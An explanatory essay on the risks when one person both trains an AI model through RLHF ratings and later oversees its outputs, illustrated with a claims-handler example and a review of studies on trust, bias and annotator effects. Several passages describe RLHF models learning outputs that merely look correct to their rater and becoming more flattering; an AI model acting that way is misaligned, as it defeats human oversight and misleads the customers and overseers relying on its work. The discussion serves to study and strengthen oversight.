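# When one person is both trainer and overseer of the same AI system

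## Training an AI system, overseeing it, and doing both

A trainer helps shape how an AI system behaves before it goes into use, by writing example answers or instructions, labelling data, rating outputs, or making design choices such as what to reward. An overseer checks the system's outputs or behaviour once it is running and can reject, correct or stop them. One person can easily be both, since someone who knows the work well enough to rate it usually knows it well enough to check it. However, having trained the system may make that person's checks less reliable.

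Take a home insurer that wants a language model to draft replies to customers' claims. The company asks one of its claims handlers to spend the spring rating draft replies, and its engineers train the model on her ratings. In the autumn the same handler sits at the other end of the process. A draft comes up on her screen, and she approves it, edits it or throws it out before the customer sees anything. (A real project would have many raters. One is enough to show the problem.)

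The usual term "human in the loop" obscures the handler's double role. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that it covers both an annotator who labels examples for a learning system and a manager who can override a hiring recommendation. They instead sort people by causal role, separating those who are necessary to produce the output from those who can intervene in a process that runs without them. They reserve "human oversight" for the second group, so the handler, whose signature is compulsory, would count as part of the process rather than as an overseer. For her case, it is more useful to apply the term more widely and count anyone who can reject a draft as an overseer.

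### How ratings become behaviour

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard three-stage training recipe for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The recipe starts from a model that has only learned to continue text.

The handler begins by writing good replies to a set of real enquiries. Engineers then adjust the model to make her reply to each enquiry more probable, word by word. This is supervised learning, and it teaches the model the general form of a claims letter.

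Next she ranks. The model produces several drafts for one enquiry and she puts them in order. Ouyang and colleagues had their raters rank between four and nine outputs at a time, and a ranking of four yields six pairwise comparisons, a ranking of nine thirty-six. These comparisons train a second model, the reward model, which takes an enquiry and a draft and returns a single number, r. Training sets the numbers so that the gap between two drafts predicts her choice:

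P(she prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of two points means she should pick A about 88% of the time.

In the last stage, the model drafts replies to new enquiries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model towards whatever scores well. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the supervised version. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody has to read the drafts in this stage, because the reward model scores them in place of the handler. Her few thousand choices therefore shape letters she has never seen, including letters about kinds of claim she never ranked.

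Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", which is why optimizing it too hard gives bad results. RLHF is now only one part of a longer training process, in which developers also reward models directly for answers that a program can verify. A program can't verify whether a letter to a customer with a wet ceiling is good, so training on this sort of task still depends on somebody's opinion.

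### What the overseer does

Before release, someone has to decide whether the system should be deployed. NIST's *Manage*, part of the US standards agency's playbook on AI risk, describes determining whether the system achieves its intended purpose and whether deployment should proceed. At the insurer, the handler might read a few hundred test drafts and report how many are wrong.

After release, several people share the work. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce risk, and divide it into layers. The handler who stops one bad letter is doing real-time oversight. Someone who reads three months of letters, notices too many refusals for storm damage and has the model retrained is doing systemic oversight. A compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues put developers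 in the systemic layer, so on their account some mixing of the two roles is normal. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define oversight more narrowly. They accept that an overseer may also make engineering decisions, but they don't count those decisions as oversight.

Under the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its outputs and stop it safely (European Commission, *Article 14*). A letter-drafting tool may well not count as high-risk. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. The article contains no rule against an overseer who also trained the system. *Trust and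 Transparency in AI* (2025), a paper on industry practice, notes more broadly that the Act doesn't specify how independent overseers must be or what qualifications they need.

### Four ways the check could weaken

Nobody seems to have run the direct experiment, which would compare how many errors a model's trainers catch with how many outsiders catch in the same model. We can still infer at least four ways the double role might do harm, and they involve quite different failures.

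The most familiar problem is attachment. The handler may like the letters because she spent weeks shaping them. Or she may see a fault but hesitate to report it because the report would lead back to her own ratings. Accountants call this the self-review threat. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, warns in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that entities evaluating themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders. Gal (2024) describes a related conflict in safety testing in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*. The designer of a safety measure wants to close its loopholes and the attacker wants to find them, so a person with both jobs may go easy on one. He advises giving the jobs to different people.

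A blind spot can lead the handler to approve a mistake even without such a motive. Suppose she wrongly believes that the policy never covers damage from a slow leak. In spring she ranks refusals of these claims above acceptances, and the model learns to refuse them. In autumn she reviews one of its refusals and approves it because it looks right to her, even if she is honest, careful and indifferent to the model's reputation.

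Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the arithmetic for software that AI models both write and test, and it carries over. Let b be the chance that the builder gets a given case wrong and t the chance that the checker misses that error. If the two fail independently on any one case, the share of all cases in which an error gets past both is

P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

If the checker's misses were unrelated to the builder's weaknesses, the expected result would be the product of the averages. The covariance is the amount added because the checker is weak on the same cases as the builder.

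In an invented example, 800 of every 1,000 claims are routine and 200 involve leaks. The model gets 5% of the routine claims and 30% of the leak claims wrong, which makes 40 and 60 bad drafts, or 100 in total. The handler misses 10% of the errors on routine claims and 60% of those on leak claims, so 40 wrong letters go out, 4 about routine claims and 36 about leaks. Her miss rate averaged over all claims is 20%, but a checker who missed 20% of errors on both kinds of claim would let through only 20 wrong letters.

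Ghanem turns this into a ratio that a company could measure by dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own errors by the miss rate on seeded errors, which are known faults that someone else planted. Here the ratio is 40% over 20%, or 2, where 1 would indicate independence. Some claims are hard for anyone to check, so a checker who didn't build the system may also have a ratio above 1. The double role matters only to the extent that the trainer's ratio is higher than that checker's.

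RLHF can also leave a model with errors that its handler is bad at spotting, because a draft can earn a higher score by being more correct or just by looking more correct to her. Suppose she knows the leak rules perfectly but, when reading fast, trusts letters that cite a clause number. Training will then favour clause numbers, whether or not the clause applies. The faults she notices tend to disappear and the faults she overlooks stay, so by autumn the remaining errors are largely the ones she is worst at seeing. Whether a different handler would catch them depends on how common the habit is. If most handlers trust clause numbers, a new one will miss the same errors.

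The system can also influence the person. Baum and Laux imagine a clinician overseeing an early-warning system in intensive care, whose sense of what a patient in danger looks like has gradually come to match the system's predictions. The change persists even when she overrides an alert. The handler has read a couple of thousand drafts by autumn, and a curt refusal that she would have sent back in spring may now seem ordinary to her. Any long-serving overseer runs this risk, but a trainer's exposure to the system starts earlier.

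### The case for the informed overseer

The argument that familiarity is the handler's main qualification is as serious as the preceding argument that it is a liability. She remembers which rankings she was unsure about and that the training set contained hardly any flood claims. She also knows the company wanted every letter to a customer who mentions illness to offer a phone call, so she notices when the offer is missing, while someone unfamiliar with the training would see nothing wrong with the letter.

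Sterz and colleagues list four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and suitable intentions. Being both trainer and overseer should strengthen a person's knowledge but puts their intentions in some doubt. The effect on intentions could go either way, since angry customers will ring the handler who signed the letter, which gives the handler a reason to catch errors.

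Policy writers recognize that inside knowledge helps an assessor. NTIA observes that a developer's own assessment benefits from access to relevant material, and that in 2024 internal evaluation was more mature than independent evaluation. It still thinks self-assessment is unlikely to be enough. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a Center for Democracy & Technology report, says that the least independent assessors have privileged access that allows thorough self-examination, while the most independent can probe a company's claims without limits on what they ask. Baum and Laux discuss a person who both operates and oversees a running system. They say that the operating role brings engagement and familiarity but may reduce critical distance. They accept that sometimes no other overseer is available, and in that case they would add an independent check at another layer or have the system show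 the operator where her judgment departs from an outside benchmark.

The leak example shows what the disagreement is about, though not who is right. A stranger who misses half of all errors, evenly spread, lets through 50 wrong letters, while the handler lets through 40. In that example, the stranger is the better overseer only with a miss rate below 40%. The choice therefore depends on both how closely the trainer's misses track the model's errors and how much skill the company loses by replacing her.

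### Same person, same team, same company

Official guidance mostly favours separating the two roles. NIST's *Audience* (2023) recommends, as a best practice, that the people who build and use models be separate from those who verify and validate them. NIST's *Measure* calls for internal experts who were not front-line developers, independent assessors, or both. Ghanem cites a software standard, IEEE 1012, that extends the separation to technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. These measures separate people by their position in an organisation, but only some of the four routes depend on position.

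Suppose the insurer gives the approvals to a colleague instead. She has no ratings of her own to defend, though she may not want to embarrass a friend. But if the same manager taught both women that slow leaks are never covered, she will approve the same wrong refusals. Hiring an outside firm removes the friendship and the shared boss, but its staff will make the same mistake if they learned the trade from the same handbook. Someone in the same office who used to draft policy wordings might catch the error quickly. Ghanem therefore treats independence as a property of a pair, since the same checker can be independent of one builder and not of another.

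Other remedies are just as narrow. Hiding which drafts come from "her" model might reduce the handler's attachment to it, but wouldn't change her belief about leaks. A course on leak cover would correct that belief but wouldn't change her trust in clause numbers. If she had to record her own decision before opening the draft, the model's habits would influence her less, but she would still get leaks wrong. A company's statement that it has "separated the roles" therefore explains very little unless the company also says which of these failures it was worried about.

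### Should judges be kept apart too?

Machine learning already has one strict rule of separation, the train-test split, which forbids training on the test data. Gal explains it with brain scans. A flexible enough system can memorise where the tumours are in the scans it was trained on, score perfectly when tested on those same scans, and then fail on the next patient. Competition organisers therefore keep a private test set. They also have to partly hide the scores on it, because a team that learns only whether it did better than last time can, over many attempts, tune its system to that test set.

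The rule covers questions but not who marks the answers. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so that no customer had prompts in both the training set and the test set. But the roughly 40 contractors who produced the training data also did the main evaluations. The researchers also hired a second group of raters who had produced no training data. These raters came from the same vendors but were hired without the screening test, so the two groups differed in how they were selected as well as in whether they had helped with the training.

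The argument for extending the rule is that under RLHF the model partly learns what its judge will approve. Testing it on new enquiries shows whether it can handle them, but not whether its letters are good or just likely to get this handler's approval. To find that out, the insurer needs a held-out overseer, someone whose verdicts never go into training the system. The argument against is that a judge, unlike a fixed list of answers, can look up the policy, change her mind and learn from a complaint. And if the company wants letters this particular handler would sign, she is the right person to ask. That defence fails if the company wants correct letters, because her signature is then only evidence of correctness, and training has already used that evidence.

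It is also hard to keep an overseer held out of training. Each rejection she records can be used directly as a training example, and systemic oversight, as Gaube and colleagues describe it, includes retraining the system on the findings from monitoring. When the engineers use her corrections to train the next version, she becomes one of its trainers.

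## People who judge an AI they trained themselves

Correcting a system's mistakes is one of the most obvious ways to train it. It also makes people look closely at what the system gets wrong, which could leave them either attached to the system or fed up with it. Research on human teams has found that people trust a leader who considers their input and lose trust in one who ignores it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) therefore predicted that people would trust a system more if it improved after they corrected it, and less if it didn't. Instead, the people who made corrections trusted the system less in both cases.

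### Correcting a face detector

The researchers recruited online workers to review an AI that supposedly found faces in photographs. They had actually placed the boxes around the "detected" faces by hand, without any AI, which let them set exactly how often the system failed. Each person saw three rounds of 30 photographs, and 18 of the 90 contained a mistake, either a missed face or a box around something else. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

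One group only marked each photograph as right or wrong, and the researchers told them their answers would go to the research team afterwards. The other group also corrected the mistakes by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from the corrections between rounds, and added a 45-second pause for the supposed update. Everyone estimated the system's accuracy after each round. At the end, they rated their agreement with three statements about trust, including "The system performs reliably."

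The 153 people in the final analysis had all seen the system make the same number of mistakes, but those who made repairs estimated its accuracy as lower and reported trusting it less. Both effects were small, accounting for roughly 4% and 5% of the variation in people's answers. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that the failures are easier to recall because repairing a box takes more effort than agreeing with the system.

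This is the opposite of the attachment we would expect from the self-review threat. However, the people who did the repairs also believed that the system was learning from them, so the two groups differed in two ways. The 2020 experiment can't show which difference mattered.

Six years later, the same team took up that problem in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), which reports three experiments. The first used the face detector again, with accuracy fixed at 80%, but this time there were four groups. Two groups made repairs and two only marked right or wrong, and one group in each pair was told that the system would update. The researchers recruited two new groups and reused their 2020 data for the other two, for a total of 107 people. Each main comparison has one old and one new group on either side, which limits the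 harm from reusing data, but the experiment still isn't an independent replication.

Believing that the system was learning had no significant effect on perceived accuracy (F(1,103) = 0.17, p = 0.676, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if belief had no effect). The paper reports a borderline but non-significant effect of making repairs (F(1,103) = 3.71, p = 0.050), although an F of 3.71 corresponds to a p of about 0.057, which is also not significant. Neither factor had a significant effect on trust. People who had made repairs were significantly more likely to think the system had got worse over the session (F(1,103) = 3.95, p < 0.050), although it hadn't changed.

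Honeycutt and colleagues describe these results more strongly than their tests allow. They write in the abstract that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively correct answer. That was true in 2020, but in the 2026 experiment the effect on perceived accuracy was borderline and there was no effect on trust. Correcting obvious mistakes probably makes people judge the AI somewhat more harshly, but the evidence is one clear result and one borderline result that share some data.

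I would not put much weight on the finding about belief either.

 

With about 27 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. People who were told that the system was updating also agreed only mildly that it used their feedback correctly, averaging 4.71 on a seven-point scale. The claims handler knows that her ratings shaped the model, so any effect of that knowledge could be larger for her.

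### When the right answer is less obvious

Whether a box contains a face is a matter of fact, but two competent handlers might disagree about whether a letter is good. The other two experiments in the 2026 paper used a task with more room for opinion. A real program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and listed the five words that counted most in each decision. To give it faults that people could correct, the researchers trained it on only the first 70% of each book and reversed its values for three words, so that "hardware", for example, counted towards history.

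One group only reviewed the program's output. A second group corrected its decisions and rated the relevance of its five words, and a third also rewrote the list. The researchers told the second and third groups that the program would update between rounds, but it did not. Everyone saw three rounds of 15 passages, and the program was right about 80% of them in each round. The first of these experiments used online workers. The second used computer science students at the University of Florida and varied the order of the passages, in case the order had affected the first result.

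| Experiment | People | Effect of fuller feedback on perceived accuracy | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | Lower: F(1,147) = 6.99, p < 0.01 | Lower: F(1,147) = 7.61, p < 0.01 |
| Faces, 2026 | 107 | Not significant: F(1,103) = 3.71, p = 0.050 | Not significant |
| Textbooks, online workers | 144 | Not significant: F(2,137) = 0.951, p = 0.389 | Not significant: F(2,141) = 0.846, p = 0.431 |
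| Textbooks, students | 94 | Not significant: F(2,91) = 0.871, p = 0.422 | Not significant: F(2,101) = 1.509, p = 0.226 |

Giving feedback on the textbook program didn't make people judge it more harshly, but everyone's opinion changed over time. Estimates of accuracy fell between the first and last rounds of the 2026 face experiment. In both textbook experiments they rose, even in the group that gave no feedback, although the program never improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people who kept reading the program's five-word explanations came to accept its way of reasoning. If so, this is the kind of influence Baum and Laux imagined in their intensive-care clinician, and it took about twenty minutes. It also affected people who had no reason to think they were training anything, so it would be a problem for any overseer.

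The researchers think the difference between faces and textbooks comes from how subjective the feedback was. That is plausible, but they didn't vary subjectivity within one task, and they acknowledge that the textbook program also explained its decisions more fully. The textbook decisions were as clear-cut as the face decisions, since every passage came from one kind of book or the other, and only the choice of words was a matter of opinion.

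Earlier research on systems that people adjust to their own taste does give them some support. In one study they cite, people who could change the weights in an academic paper recommender found the same recommendations more relevant. This is closer to what would worry us about the handler. She might become more critical of the model after fixing wrong policy numbers in its letters, but fonder of it after teaching it her preferred tone.

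### The feeling that a system is "mine"

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not one legally owns it. According to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), a paper on AI tools that users personalise, this feeling can develop through controlling a thing, knowing it intimately and investing oneself in it. Someone who has rated a few thousand of an AI's drafts has done some of each. The paper also describes the "I designed it myself" effect, in which people value an outcome more because they helped create it. In research on AI-assisted writing that the paper reviews, people felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, but not when the system merely personalised it for them.

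People who customise chatbots describe something similar. In *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), several participants felt more confident in an AI's answers because they had set its tone, values, sources or boundaries. Some felt more attached to it, and others felt some responsibility to keep refining or using it. Several respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) thought of the system they had adapted as "their AI". That paper also points out that people can feel strong ownership of work they couldn't have produced alone, which may be the work they are least able to check. These findings don't show whether the extra confidence was a mistake, since a chatbot that someone has given good sources may well deserve more trust.

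*Positive Interactions With Intelligent Technology Through Psychological Ownership* (Dalangin, Gordon and Roy, 2024) studied people who trained a system themselves. About 350 online participants taught an agent to play Tetris. After each piece the agent placed, the participant could press one key to encourage it or another to discourage it, and the program adjusted its 47 numerical weights accordingly. Participants had up to 20 minutes for training. They trained one agent for ordinary Tetris and another for a harder version in which the blocks had to fill columns instead of rows. The researchers then had every agent play 1,000 pieces and calculated its average points per piece.

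The study measured the gain in trust by asking people how trustworthy they found AI before the experiment and how trustworthy they found their own agent afterwards, both on a five-point scale. People whose trust rose more were more satisfied with their agent's performance (r = 0.50 for the ordinary game and 0.66 for the harder one), but gains in trust were not significantly related to how well the agent played.

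It is tempting to conclude that people trusted their agents for reasons unrelated to quality. However, Dalangin and colleagues had deliberately built an agent that would play about equally well whoever trained it, unless the trainer did something extreme. When scores barely differ, there isn't much for trust to track. There is also a hint that people did notice quality. The agent's design suited the ordinary game better than the harder one, and trust rose less, or even fell, in the harder one. (The harder game may have put people off for other reasons.)

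The evidence for ownership comes from one question about whether people would rather use their own agent or a pre-trained one. The researchers treated a preference for one's own agent as a sign of ownership. In the ordinary game, people with this preference had gained an average of 1.24 points of trust, compared with 0.53 for those who preferred the pre-trained agent. In the harder game, the first group had gained 0.70 points and the second had lost 0.41.

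These figures can be explained without ownership. Someone who has watched her agent play well has an ordinary reason to trust it and to choose it over one she knows nothing about. The study had no questionnaire that measured ownership directly and no group that worked with an agent they hadn't trained. The researchers accept that without such a group they can't conclude that training caused the rise in trust.

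### Supervisors and the people they hired

Management researchers have spent longer on the related problem of how supervisors judge employees they chose themselves. A person who has made a decision tends to interpret later evidence in its favour, partly to avoid admitting a mistake. The researchers call this escalation of commitment.

*Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015) describes a field study, published by Schoorman in 1988, in which supervisors in a large public organisation rated their employees. Compared with employees they had played no part in hiring, supervisors gave higher ratings to those whose hiring they had supported and, to a lesser degree, lower ratings to those hired against their advice. By analogy, a trainer who disliked the company's rating instructions might be unusually hard on the resulting model.

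Schoorman had no outside measure of how good the employees were. The supervisors may have been good at hiring, in which case the people they supported deserved their higher ratings. Angelovski and colleagues therefore ran a laboratory version with 384 students. Each "manager" read candidates' personality questionnaires and picked one candidate. The manager was then given that person, a candidate he had passed over, and a third employee he had played no part in choosing. All three answered the same two open questions about a business case. The manager graded the answers out of 100, and so did three outside experts who didn't know which employee was which.

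Managers gave the employees they had picked an average score of 72, while experts gave the same answers 56. Managers also scored the other employees higher than the experts did, but only by 5 or 6 points. That leaves a bias of about 10 points towards their own picks, which was statistically significant (p = 0.017).

When managers' pay depended on how well the experts thought their employees had done, they no longer favoured their own picks, but there was weak evidence that they marked down the person they had passed over (p = 0.064). The same pattern appeared when managers had to do the task themselves before grading (p = 0.075). In that version, the managers who did the task best were the most biased, though there were only 30 of them. This slightly weakens the argument that an expert trainer will make a careful overseer.

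Employees who had played no part in the hiring, but knew whom the manager had picked, showed the same bias. On average, they gave that person 67 and the passed-over candidate 53, while the experts gave both about 56. A colleague who takes over the handler's approvals may therefore be biased too if she knows that the handler, or their boss, is proud of the model.

Other results are mixed. In *Bias in performance ratings*, a laboratory study of 210 people, participants overrated the candidate they had chosen but didn't underrate the one they had rejected. Some other hiring studies found no clear bias. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a manager who picks an employee hasn't taught that employee how to answer. A generous grade could also mean that the manager overlooked a fault or that he saw it and forgave it. Kramer and Maas (2020) examine the first possibility in *Selective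 Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias*. At the insurer, the wrong letter would go out in both cases, but pointing out the fault would help only if the handler had overlooked it.

### Opinions and missed errors

These findings may differ because of what the person contributed. People who repaired obvious mistakes judged the system more harshly or didn't change their opinion, while people who made a choice or adjusted a system to their taste tended to judge it more favourably. In RLHF the handler mostly chooses between drafts, which is more like picking a candidate than redrawing a box. Her later corrections might make her harsher. This explanation is a guess, since no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of training.

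A bigger obstacle to applying these results to oversight is that they concern trust, estimates of accuracy and overall grades, rather than how well people catch errors. Suppose two people each review 100 letters, 20 of which are wrong. The first rejects all 20 and guesses that the system is right 65% of the time. The second rejects only 10 of the wrong letters, along with 10 good ones, and guesses 80%. The first person is a much better overseer, even though the second person's estimate is correct. The relevant measure is the false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that an overseer accepts as right, which is 0% for the first person and 50% for the second.

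Honeycutt and colleagues collected data that could give a false approval rate. Everyone in the 2020 study marked each photograph as right or wrong, but the researchers used these answers only to exclude people who judged fewer than 75% of either the sound or the faulty photographs correctly. Comparing how many errors the two groups missed would be a useful first step and would need no new participants.

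Even so, it would test only part of the problem. The face detector didn't learn from anyone, so its mistakes didn't depend on what its "trainers" believed or tended to overlook. That means the experiment couldn't reproduce the slow-leak case, in which the model repeats its trainer's mistake. The Tetris agents did learn from their trainers, but nobody asked the trainers to find bad moves. Experiments on programmers' confirmation bias come closer to testing how people find faults, but the programmers weren't judging AI systems they had trained.

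### The missing experiment

A direct test would have people review both a model they trained and one that someone else trained. For example, Anna and Ben could each rate draft letters for the same kind of insurance claim, and researchers would train a separate model on each person's ratings. Anna and Ben would then both review letters from the two models without being told which model wrote each one, and specialists who took no part in the training would decide which letters are wrong.

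Let m(A, B) be Anna's false approval rate on letters from Ben's model, and so on for the other combinations. The effect of having trained the model is

effect = ½ × [m(A, A) − m(B, A) + m(B, B) − m(A, B)]

If Anna is a better reviewer than Ben, m(A, A) and m(A, B) are both lower, and the effect cancels out. If the errors in Anna's model are harder to spot, m(A, A) and m(B, A) are both higher, and that effect also cancels out. A positive result means that trainers miss more of their own model's errors than a stranger with the same experience would.

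The experiment needn't be very large. Suppose strangers miss 30% of errors and trainers miss 40%, each person sees 20 wrong letters from each model, and the true gap varies between pairs with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. About 15 pairs would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A gap of 5 points would take more than 50 pairs. Most of the effort would go into reading, because if one letter in ten is wrong, each person has to review 400 letters.

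Three additions would help explain the result. Telling some people which letters came from their own model would show how much of the gap came from attachment rather than mistaken beliefs. Planting some errors would show whether trainers missed more faults in general or only the ones their own model tended to make. Adding a group of reviewers who had never trained a model would show how much rating drafts improves a person's checking, the benefit the insurer would lose by bringing in a complete outsider.

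It would also help to ask everyone how well they thought each model had learned particular rules, such as the one on slow leaks. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) used a similar measure with 87 people who taught a simulated robot to sort objects into bins. Each teacher estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the robot understood a rule, and the researchers subtracted the robot's actual performance on the objects the rule covered. In the insurance experiment, the same subtraction would show whether the trainers who overestimate their model on leak claims are also the ones who approve its wrong letters about leaks.

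## Annotators and models that shape each other

A model that really trains on people's work, unlike the face detector, can pick up their habits and mistakes. The model can also influence people, who tend to move towards its answer if they see it before giving their own. The claims handler is exposed to both effects.

### The writer's habits in the model

In the late 2010s, researchers often paid crowdworkers to write the examples for their language datasets, and a few workers wrote most of them. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether models trained on this data were learning the task or the habits of those few workers. For example, if one worker tends to make the right answers to her multiple-choice questions longer than the wrong ones, a model can do well on her questions by picking the longest answer. If her questions are in both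 the training and test sets, the test won't show that the model is relying on answer length.

The study used three datasets. Workers had written multiple-choice questions about science for OpenBookQA and about everyday knowledge for CommonsenseQA. For MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. The model was BERT, a small Google language model that was close to the best available at the time.

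Geva and colleagues first added a code to each example to identify its writer. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the rise on CommonsenseQA could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). They then removed the code and trained BERT to recognise the five most prolific writers from the text alone. The model did this well on CommonsenseQA, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but scored below 0.5 on MNLI.

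Finally, they tested the model only on writers whose work was not in its training data, and compared its accuracy there with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size. The last column of the table gives the results for five groups of five less prolific writers.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without writer's code | Accuracy with code | Change in accuracy on unseen writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
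| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

The 23-point fall on OpenBookQA comes from a test set of only about 44 questions, so its exact size is unreliable. But accuracy fell by at least 12 points for all five groups, which is hard to explain by chance. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for about half the groups and rose for the rest.

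Accuracy might fall on an unfamiliar writer's questions because they are harder. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that person's examples into the training set, removing other examples to keep its size the same. If the questions were just hard, training on a few of them shouldn't help much with the rest. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the top five writers. It barely changed on MNLI, which had far more examples and depended less on a few people. The gains show that BERT benefited from learning a particular writer's habits. They don't directly reverse the 23-point fall, which involved different writers, and accuracy on some of the prolific writers hadn't fallen in the first place.

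This evidence comes from an old model and from people who wrote whole questions. The handler writes some example letters but mostly ranks drafts, so she has fewer ways to influence the training data. The evidence also concerns the model's accuracy, and doesn't show how many of its errors the writers would have caught.

### Personal habits and shared ones

People's personal habits also affect how they rate. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict people's ratings of texts. Their data contained 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive the texts were. The model predicted ratings much better when it was told who the rater was, as long as it had trained on other ratings by that person.

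The code was useless with new raters, as expected, but surprisingly, their age, gender, race and education were almost useless too. These details had helped with familiar raters, but mainly when a rater's combination of traits was unique and so identified the person. An insurer therefore can't assume that a second handler will have different habits just because she is older or went to a different kind of school.

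A model trained by RLHF usually isn't told which annotator gave each rating, so it has to learn one way of writing that suits them all. Adding a code that identifies the annotator may not help much. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that a single set of shared weights learned individual habits poorly when given only a code, and suggests that it learned an average of the annotators. Using a separate set of weights for each annotator worked better.

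Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, work out what survives this averaging. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model. In their account, rater k has a bias θₖ towards some feature that has nothing to do with quality. If draft A has the feature and draft B doesn't, then

P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ))

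Suppose three handlers have biases of 2, 1 and 0 towards letters that cite a clause number. When only one of two equally good letters cites a clause number, they pick it 88%, 73% and 50% of the time. Their average bias is 1, and they differ from it by +1, 0 and −1. Ferrara and colleagues prove that a model can absorb the average but not the differences, because it writes the same letter whoever will read it. If the first handler had done all the rating, the average would be her bias of 2, and the model could absorb all of it. A model is therefore most exposed to a person's quirks when that person is its only trainer, and adding more raters dilutes them.

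Adding raters doesn't correct a bias they all share. To show this, Ferrara and colleagues signed each answer with a first name that suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour certain names. The average bias was enough to decide roughly seven in ten choices between equally good answers. The model used the names evenly at first, but after standard DPO training it used the favoured kind 96% of the time.

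It is also impossible to tell from the votes whether a shared preference is a bias. Raters who all like clause numbers for no good reason produce the same votes as raters responding to a real improvement. If every handler at the insurer wrongly believes that slow leaks are never covered, their agreement will look like competence. Ferrara and colleagues can correct for a shared bias by estimating it separately from quality. Their method removed 81% to 95% of the shift in the simulation, and about half of the extra length that DPO produced when trained on real annotators' preferences. But someone has to identify the suspect feature before the method can correct for it, and nobody at the insurer suspects the leak rule.

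Ouyang and colleagues tested how much of what InstructGPT's reward models learned was specific to the labellers who trained them. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been left out once. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of new ones. Since guessing would get 50%, about seven-eighths of the models' advantage over guessing carried over to new labellers. All the labellers had worked from the same instructions, however, so what carried over could include shared mistakes as well as good judgement.

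In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the experiment with Anna and Ben. They went back to 530 people who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier and had each talk to four models without knowing which was which. One had been tuned to that person's own ratings and another to the pooled ratings of all 1,500 original participants. People preferred both to an untuned model, but the personal version was only slightly more popular than the pooled one. Both tuned models were also wordier and more flattering, an effect of training on approval that the next section discusses.

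So people don't seem to strongly prefer a model fitted to their own taste. But they had given only about 46 ratings each on average, compared with the handler's couple of thousand, and tastes may change in two years. The pooled ratings also included each person's own, so nobody judged a model trained only by strangers. Kirk and colleagues measured which model people liked, but not how many errors they caught.

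*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds a larger personal component. Reward models given no information about a user pick the answer that suits that user 70% to 75% of the time, compared with 98% to 99% for a judge given the user's own criteria. But the benchmark's items come from individual users' stated needs, so it contains more personal preference than most work does. Claims letters, for example, all have to follow the same policy, so most of what handlers pass on to a model is probably shared among them, including their mistakes.

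### Testing with people who didn't train the model

Geva and colleagues recommend that different people produce the training and test data. This disjoint annotator split extends the train-test split from questions to the people who write them. In the same year, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of labellers who had trained it. A good score may show only that the model has learned to satisfy those labellers. They used the same pool anyway, but printed samples so that readers could judge the results. The researchers' own choices among four texts matched the labellers' only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time.

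An insurer with five handlers could borrow Ouyang and colleagues' rotation, using ratings it already has. It would train a reward model on four handlers' ratings, test how well the model predicts the fifth's choices, and repeat this with each of the others left out in turn. A large drop in accuracy for one handler would show that she judges differently from the rest. The cases where she and the others disagree would be a good place to look for mistakes, whether hers or theirs.

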